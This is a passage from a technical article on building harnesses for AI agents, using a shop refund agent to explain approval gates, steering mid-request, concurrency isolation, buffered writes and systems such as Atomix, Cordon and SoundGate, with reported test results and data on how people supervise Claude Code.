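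EffectMatch ties each approval to a version of the task's state, so if someone approves a payment to a vendor and then blocks that vendor, the approval lapses. It also ties each approval to one run. In 45 tests that used an approval from a different run, EffectMatch rejected every one. When Zhang and colleagues removed this protection, all 45 went through.

The hard part is choosing which facts to recheck. If any change in the shop's records voided an approval, a busy shop might never complete a refund. If the harness checked only that at least $40 was left, it would miss a colleague's refund of $15, which might well have changed the supervisor's mind. For a refund, it seems worth asking again if there has been any other payment on the same order. A brief gap still remains between the recheck and the payment, which only the payment service can close.

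#### The user steers while a request is open

The supervisor has the refund request on their screen when the user writes "give store credit instead". Three seconds later, the supervisor approves the refund without having seen the message.

The harness has to withdraw the open request when the user's message arrives. Expiry and a balance recheck don't help here, because the approval is fresh and the money is available. Joshi's rules for a stop would work well for this: each request has its own ID, the harness doesn't accept an answer to a withdrawn request, and the model is told that nobody refused the action. Otherwise, the model might treat the withdrawal as a refusal and tell the user that the supervisor had rejected the refund.

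The harness can't always rely on the model to withdraw an approval request, because a steering message may stay queued until the person answers that request. It also can't easily tell whether a message affects the request. For example, "Mention the order number in the email" doesn't affect the refund. A cautious harness could suspend every open request when a message arrives, then restore those the model still wants and display the user's new message with them. In its guide to voice agents, OpenAI advises developers to give each changed request a revision number and discard results from outdated revisions. An approval could carry the same number.

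The supervisor's approval of the refund doesn't cover the credit, even though the amount is the same. If the shop also requires approval for credits, the harness has to make a new request.

#### The reviewer approves two of three calls

Suppose the shop plans to send the customer a free replacement. The agent requests three calls together: refund $40, cancel the replacement, and email the customer about both. The supervisor approves the cancellation and the email but rejects the refund. If the harness runs the two approved calls, the customer gets neither the replacement nor the refund, and receives an email that wrongly announces a refund.

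The supervisor should have had to approve or reject the batch as a whole. In the formula above, $c$ would then be the full set of calls, so rejecting one would reject all three, and the agent would have to propose something else. The harness must also hold all three calls until the supervisor decides, because in several frameworks, actions parallel to an approval gate still run while the gate is waiting for a decision.

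Approving every batch as a unit would be a mistake, though. If the three calls were refunds to three unrelated customers, rejecting one wouldn't justify withholding the others. So someone has to declare which calls depend on each other. OpenAI leaves this to the developer's application, which has to check the dependencies and required approvals of parallel calls.

Approving a batch as a unit also doesn't guarantee that every action in it will succeed. The payment service might reject the refund after the agent has cancelled the replacement. The harness should send the refund first and wait for confirmation before cancelling the replacement and sending the email. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rule on 80 cases with different patterns of dependency. When a step failed, EffectMatch kept the finished steps and stopped those that depended on the failed one.

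### Asking a question while the work continues

An agent doesn't have to sit idle while a person thinks. OpenAI describes how a developer can build a tool that asks the user a question asynchronously, using the same call IDs and task handles as other asynchronous tools:

1. The model calls `request_user_input_async` with a question and a task handle.
2. The application records the handle and the call ID, and shows the user the question. It doesn't return "question displayed" as a result, because the only valid result is the user's answer.
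3. The model continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. When the user replies, the application returns the answer under the original call ID.
5. If the model needs the answer before its next step, it calls the wait tool.
6. If the user dismisses the question or the application stops waiting, it returns an explicit "no answer", and the model decides how to proceed.

In OpenAI's example, the model asks whether a report is for executives or engineers and gathers facts in the meantime. The refund agent could ask, "Card refund or store credit?" While it waits, it can check the stock, look up the order and draft the parts of the email that would be the same either way. It should not issue the refund or credit, or send the email, until it has the answer.

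The tool that asks the user for approval doesn't block other calls. It only returns the answer as text for the model to read, so a model that didn't wait could call the refund tool while the question was still on the user's screen. "No answer" is not consent. If a step needs permission, the harness has to hold the call until the user approves it.

*Agent-First Tool API* describes an asynchronous version of approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves it with all its arguments and gives the agent an ID for the pending request. The agent can work on something else, and once the reviewer approves, the system runs the saved call. Saving the call keeps its arguments from changing while the reviewer decides, but facts such as an account balance can still change, so the system should recheck them before running the call.

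### How people supervise in practice

The best public data on supervision come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user automatically approved every action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, because experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the data. Experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether they were watching and saw no need to step in or weren't paying attention. Experienced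 users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Claude sorted these reasons, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the conversations because of privacy restrictions.

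Approval fatigue happens when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they're approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users do push back when asked about something larger, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude shows them, although some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger.

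Anthropic also commissioned a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

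The decline is consistent with fatigue, though testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. The 17% is more striking because even people who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not by itself make people careful. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own files.

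### Many prompts or a few

The argument for asking about every action is that any decision about which actions are important can be wrong. If the harness wrongly treats an action as unimportant and doesn't ask, the person has no chance to catch the mistake. Willison (2026) points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. He accepts that constant prompts don't work but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent test of auto mode, used requests that left the scope or risk of an action unclear. It found that auto mode missed a higher share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, particularly because it didn't check file edits. A person may also know something that isn't in the conversation, for instance that a colleague has already promised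 the customer a refund by phone.

The case for asking rarely is that people approve nearly everything and many avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If a harness asks about every file edit, users may turn off its prompts entirely. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells an agent that is more useful when it asks less. But it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

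The evidence favours asking for approval only before writes that are hard to undo. Such writes seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls would ask about four times. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and the share would be much higher for a shop's agent that issues refunds and sends emails, since both are hard to undo. Asking for approval of a refund and its email in one request would give the supervisor fewer prompts and a better view of how the actions fit together.

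Even when approval prompts are rare, the system needs another check after them. Most of the testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so a supervisor will sometimes approve a refund of $400 that should have been $40. The payment service should refuse any refund larger than the amount left on the order, whoever approved it.

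## Isolation: keeping concurrent work apart and holding back its effects

A limit on refunds works only if the shop's record of what is left on each order is correct, and two agents working at the same time can make it wrong. Suppose $100 of an order is still refundable. Agent A refunds $40 and agent B refunds $30. Each reads the balance, subtracts its own refund and writes back the result:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance |
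|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Writes $60 | | $60 |
| 4 | | Writes $70 | $70 |

The balance should be $30, but B's write overwrote A's, an error called a lost update. The customer has received $70 while the record shows $70 left to refund, so a third agent could bring the total to $140 on a $100 order without exceeding the recorded limit.

Isolation keeps the effects of concurrent work from reaching other work, or the outside world, until the system allows them to. Serializability, a strong form of isolation, requires concurrent work to end with the same result as running the pieces one after another in some order. Here both orders leave $30, so a result of $70 is not serializable.

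People also use "isolation" for a security sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent's code can reach. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cordon* that a sandbox doesn't determine which of an agent's changes to keep or which of its external actions should go ahead. Two agents in secure sandboxes could still lose the $40 update if both had permission to edit the order.

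### Locks and version checks

Agent A locks the balance before reading it and holds the lock until it has written $60. Agent B has to wait, then reads $60 and writes $30. The lock must cover everything from the read to the write, because if A locked the balance only during each call, B could still read $100 while A's model was generating the write call.

Locks make other work wait. Databases usually hold them for milliseconds, but an agent might hold one for minutes while its model reasons. Locks can also cause deadlock. If A holds the order record and waits for the stock record, while B holds the stock record and waits for the order record, neither can continue.

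A version check lets both agents proceed. Suppose the balance is at version 7 when they read it. A asks the database to save $60 only if the version is still 7. It is, so the database saves the new balance and raises the version to 8. B's write also requires version 7, so it fails. B then reads $60 and writes $30. The drawback is that B has to redo any reasoning that relied on the $100.

The database must compare the version and write the new value in a single step. If the agent checked the version in a separate call, the balance could change before the write. A similar gap remains when a harness rechecks an approved refund just before sending it, and a payment service that accepted conditional writes could close it.

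For simple arithmetic, the agent could instead send "subtract $30" and let the database calculate the new value. This avoids lost updates, but repeating the request would subtract another $30, so the request needs an idempotency key.

### Separate workspaces

Subagents can't overwrite each other's unfinished work if each has its own copy of the files. Zeng and colleagues ran the subagents in their benchmark this way. Conflicts between the subagents' edits then appear when someone merges the copies.

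When merging code, Git reports a conflict if two agents have changed the same lines differently. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git reports nothing, but the merged program fails. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that a reviewing model often misses such problems too, because it has to infer each agent's intentions from the merged code. Each agent has tested only its own copy, so the tests need to run again after the merge.

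Separate copies don't help with a payment service. A refund made in a copy of the shop's records doesn't send the customer any money, and merging one copy that shows $60 with another that shows $70 brings back the lost-update problem.

Another approach is to give each agent different things to change. Lyu and colleagues show why this isn't always enough, using a run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Agent A had to find and repair services running a faulty version of their software, while Agent B had to create a test copy of one of those services.

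Agent A listed the services before agent B's copy existed. At 4.5 seconds, B read which version the service was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy with that version, which was faulty. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. A's final check showed the copy, but A judged it to be outside its task.

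The problem came from what the agents read. They never wrote to the same object, so assigning them separate objects wouldn't have prevented it. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version.

### What coordination costs

Lyu and colleagues compared ways of coordinating agents on ten workloads with conflicts over shared data. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. With locks, the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after another, and they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. With version checks at the end of each agent's work, a single conflict forced an agent to start again. Agents restarted 0.95 times per trial on average, took slightly longer than running in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

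The CoAgent system sets an order for the agents in advance but lets them all work at once. When one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies the second agent, and its model selects which actions to repair. Each write has an inverse, so the system can undo and reapply writes that happened in the wrong order.

Compared with running the work in sequence, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens and stayed within 5% on correctness. But its guarantee depends on the models judging the notifications correctly, and the cheap model in the tests misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials. CoAgent also has to be able to reverse its writes, so it suits configuration changes better than refunds.

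Version checks did much better in tests by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*. Several agents tried to cancel or modify the same customer's order, with a GPT-4o-mini call between reading the order and changing it:

| Method | Conflicting changes per run, four agents | Conflicting changes per run, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Lock during each call | 3.0 | 7.0 |
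| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 0 |
| Version check | 0, with 3.0 writes rejected | 0, with 7.0 writes rejected |

Locking each call was no better than doing nothing. The workflow lock prevented the conflicts, but it was a single lock for all orders, so agents had to wait even when they were working on different ones.

Version checks probably did so much better here because a failed check discarded much less work. Lyu and colleagues' agents had to redo their whole task, while Mohammadi and colleagues' agents repeated one short cycle of reading, planning and writing. A shop's agent should therefore read the balance shortly before the refund and put the version check around that step, not around the whole conversation.

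A system can prevent a conflict without completing the work. In a test with GPT-4o reported in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), locking eliminated one type of conflict by silently dropping the operations that would have caused it.

The same paper found a gap in a method that checks for conflicts when an operation commits. The method skipped read-only operations, so one agent could pass outdated information to another without triggering a check. If a harness silently dropped a refund, the customer would go unpaid and the agent would have no error to report.

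### Holding writes back

A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none does. A harness can approximate this by buffering writes, which means holding the requests until the rest of the work is ready. Once a write has taken effect, the harness can only compensate for it with a second action. Database researchers call a series of steps with compensating actions a saga.

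Earlier agent systems focused on recovery. Li describes GoEX (2024) as arguing for undoing actions and confining their damage. SagaLLM (2025) applied sagas to multi-agent plans. Khan notes that this approach assumes a second action can compensate for the first.

Atomix combines compensation with buffering. A developer labels each tool according to what its writes allow:

- Atomix delays bufferable writes, such as changes to local files, until the transaction commits.
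- It performs reversible writes, such as hotel reservations, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails.
- It holds irreversible writes, such as emails, until the transaction commits. Meanwhile, the model receives a message that the email is queued.

Before a transaction can commit, the harness declares that it will add no more reads or writes. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same data can arrive. If something the agent read has changed, Atomix aborts the transaction. For example, if an agent is booking a trip and the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the confirmation email.

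Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with five kinds of failure, such as a tool error or an outdated read, and ran each 100 times. Each run included an email that should not go out after the failure:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix with the wrong label on the email tool | 300 |
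| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails in matching runs where it should have. The figures for unwanted emails mostly reflect how many of the five kinds of failure each method could handle, so they don't predict how often such emails would go out in normal use. Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails, but needed more code for each tool. The wrong-label result shows that Atomix can't hold back an email if a developer has labelled the tool as safe to run immediately.

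Atomix has a clearer advantage in holding back emails than in recovering from errors. With failures injected into 30% of tool calls, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 shop tasks (57%) cleanly with Atomix and 16 (53%) with checkpoints. It completed at most 7% with the other methods.

Cordon buffers more than Atomix. It holds external actions in an outbox and puts local changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. At the end of the task, it checks everything together against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the shop's or company's rules. This can reveal problems that no single call shows, such as a cleanup that stays in the right folder but deletes far too many files.

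The outbox would also make steering much more effective. If the $40 refund were still in the outbox when the user wrote "give store credit instead", the harness could discard the refund before any money moved.

Chen and colleagues found little sign that Cordon harmed ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and completed every task in a subset of Terminal-Bench either way. In a separate set of 45 risky workflows, approving the flagged actions raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

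### Rolling back an agent's files

Cordon can undo local changes by discarding the shadow copy. In 15 trials of recovery from a failed step, this took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, largely because they didn't remove new files that Git wasn't tracking, and the task could never continue. Adding Git's clean command fixed 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

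Restoring only the files can leave the model with a conversation that describes changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the files and the conversation together at every model decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a summary of what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the summary, and lets the agent try a different approach.

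The AgentRewind tests used 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. Agents that simply kept working solved 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind had a higher final success rate with both models. It also did better than restarting with notes from earlier attempts, so keeping the good part of an attempt seems to help.

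AgentRewind can't undo calls to outside services. It doesn't repeat calls made before the restored point, because it takes their results from a log. But calls made after that point disappear from the conversation unless the agent's summary mentions them. The harness therefore has to keep its registry of writes separately, as it does for a restarted run.

### An email and a refund

These methods treat the two writes in the running example differently:

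| Method | Email | $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The customer gets the email, then a correction | The customer gets $40, and the shop tries to charge it back |
| Atomix | Waits for the transaction to commit | Waits only if the developer labels it irreversible |
| Cordon | Waits in the outbox | Waits in the outbox |
| AgentRewind | Rewinding doesn't unsend it | Rewinding doesn't recover the money |

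If the agent sends a correction, the customer has still read the first email. The refund looks easier to reverse because the shop could charge the card again, but that charge might fail. Even if it succeeded, the customer would still have been paid and then charged. For an agent that can make mistakes, it seems safer to label refunds as irreversible, even if the shop can balance its accounts afterwards.

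When the harness holds back a refund, the agent can't find out whether it succeeded until the harness sends it. If the only result so far is "queued", the agent shouldn't tell the user that the customer has the money.

When the harness releases the two writes, the refund could succeed and the email could fail. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that a harness can't make two independent services act as one transaction unless the services support it. Atomix can only report which action succeeded. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an external action unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

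### A gate in front of every write

SoundGate, the repair that Khan built for the pause and cancellation failures described earlier, checks each write separately. It is a small program that runs outside the agent framework. Before performing a write, a wrapper around the tool submits the ID of the run, a key for the write, and whether the write needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

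1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the write.
2. If the gate has already released this write, refuse the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected this write, refuse it.
4. If the write needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs a write only after the gate releases it. A thread left over from a cancelled run can keep computing, but the gate rejects any new write it submits. Reads don't pass through the gate, so other branches can keep gathering information while a write waits.

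SoundGate prevented the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks, as long as the writes went through it. In the 1,200 live runs, 215 actions had taken effect during a pause, but none did with the gate in place.

The gate added little delay compared with the 30 to 40 seconds a conversation takes. In 20 τ-bench shop conversations, it released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The test approved writes immediately, so this figure excludes the time a person would take to decide. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raised the median to between 7 and 11 milliseconds in load tests.

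#### What Khan verified

Khan proved that, in a mathematical model of the gate's rules, the gate never releases a write that is rejected, repeated or from a cancelled run, and never releases a write that needs approval before someone decides. One proof covers any number of runs and writes. Khan also used an exhaustive search to check every order of events in smaller cases, the largest with about 75 million states.

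These proofs cover the model, not the whole running program. Khan compared the program with the model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Another tool checked how two competing threads could interleave in the real code. The checking uncovered two bugs. In one, resubmitting a held write without the approval requirement released it, and a later approval could release it a second time.

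#### Every write must pass through

The guarantee fails if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, because that tool can write without going through the gate. Khan built a checker that looks for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls hidden inside other libraries. Khan also used Linux network controls to block a tool's connections to anything except the gate, so an unwrapped tool fails with an error instead of making an unapproved payment.

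A gateway can enforce this more directly if it alone holds the credentials for outside services. Zhan and colleagues use this design for devices. Their gateway checks each registered action again just before performing it, using the same lock as incoming stop commands, so a stop can't be processed between the check and the action.

SoundGate doesn't provide isolation in the database sense. It could release A's write of $60 and B's write of $70, since both are legitimate, and the $40 update would still disappear. The shop would also need a lock or version check.

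### Inside or outside the framework

Khan's case for an outside gate can be set out in six steps:

1. Nobody can recall some writes after they commit, so a stop has to act before the commit point.
2. Frameworks run several branches at once, and an approval gate pauses only its own branch.
3. A write in another branch must therefore wait for the approval, go ahead during the pause, or pass through a separate check that can hold it.
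4. Making every such write wait gives up some concurrency, so an operator who wants both concurrency and a full stop needs the separate check.
5. A check inside a framework depends on its maintainers to build it and keep it working, and an operator may use several frameworks.
6. The operator should therefore put the check outside.

A maintainer could accept the first four steps and still build the check into the framework, just before it runs each tool. Khan agrees that this is possible. Some frameworks already avoid particular failures, such as repeating completed work after a pause. A built-in check would protect developers by default, while an outside gate protects only the tools connected to it. The outside gate also adds a point of failure, because all writes have to stop if it becomes unavailable.

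The argument for putting the check outside the framework therefore depends on the fifth step, a practical claim about maintenance. It is persuasive for a company that runs several frameworks or can't wait for their maintainers. A company with one well-maintained framework might reasonably prefer a built-in check. If the gateway holds the only credentials, an outside check can also block tools that bypass the framework.

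### The refund under a gate

Suppose the shop sends refunds, credits and emails through a gate like SoundGate, and requires a supervisor's approval for refunds and credits. The refund example could then go like this:

| Time | Event | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | The agent starts the stock check and submits the refund | Holds the refund |
| 6 s | The user asks for store credit instead, and the harness rejects the refund | Records the rejection |
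| 7 s | The agent submits the credit | Holds the credit |
| 11 s | The supervisor approves the credit | Releases the credit |
| 12 s | A leftover call submits the refund again | Refuses the refund |
| 21 s | The stock result arrives, and the agent submits the email | Releases the email |

The customer gets $40 of credit and an accurate email. The refund never times out, because the request never reaches the payment service.

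But if the supervisor approves the refund at 3 seconds, the gate releases the request to the payment service, and the call times out at 13 seconds. By the time the user asks for credit, the gate can no longer withdraw the request. The same would happen if the shop didn't require approval for refunds, except that the request would go out at 1 second.

The gate would still refuse a retry under the same key, so the agent couldn't issue the refund twice by resending it. But the gate has recorded only that it released the refund, not whether the service paid it. If the first request never reached the service, refusing the retry would leave the customer without a refund.

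The gate also doesn't treat the refund and the credit as alternatives, so the customer could receive both if the supervisor approved the credit too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) offers a useful rule for this case, that an action continues to count against the budget while its outcome is uncertain. If the shop allowed $60 in total for refunds and credits on this order, it would treat the uncertain $40 refund as spent, leaving $20. The $40 credit would then have to wait until the payment service confirmed that the refund had failed.
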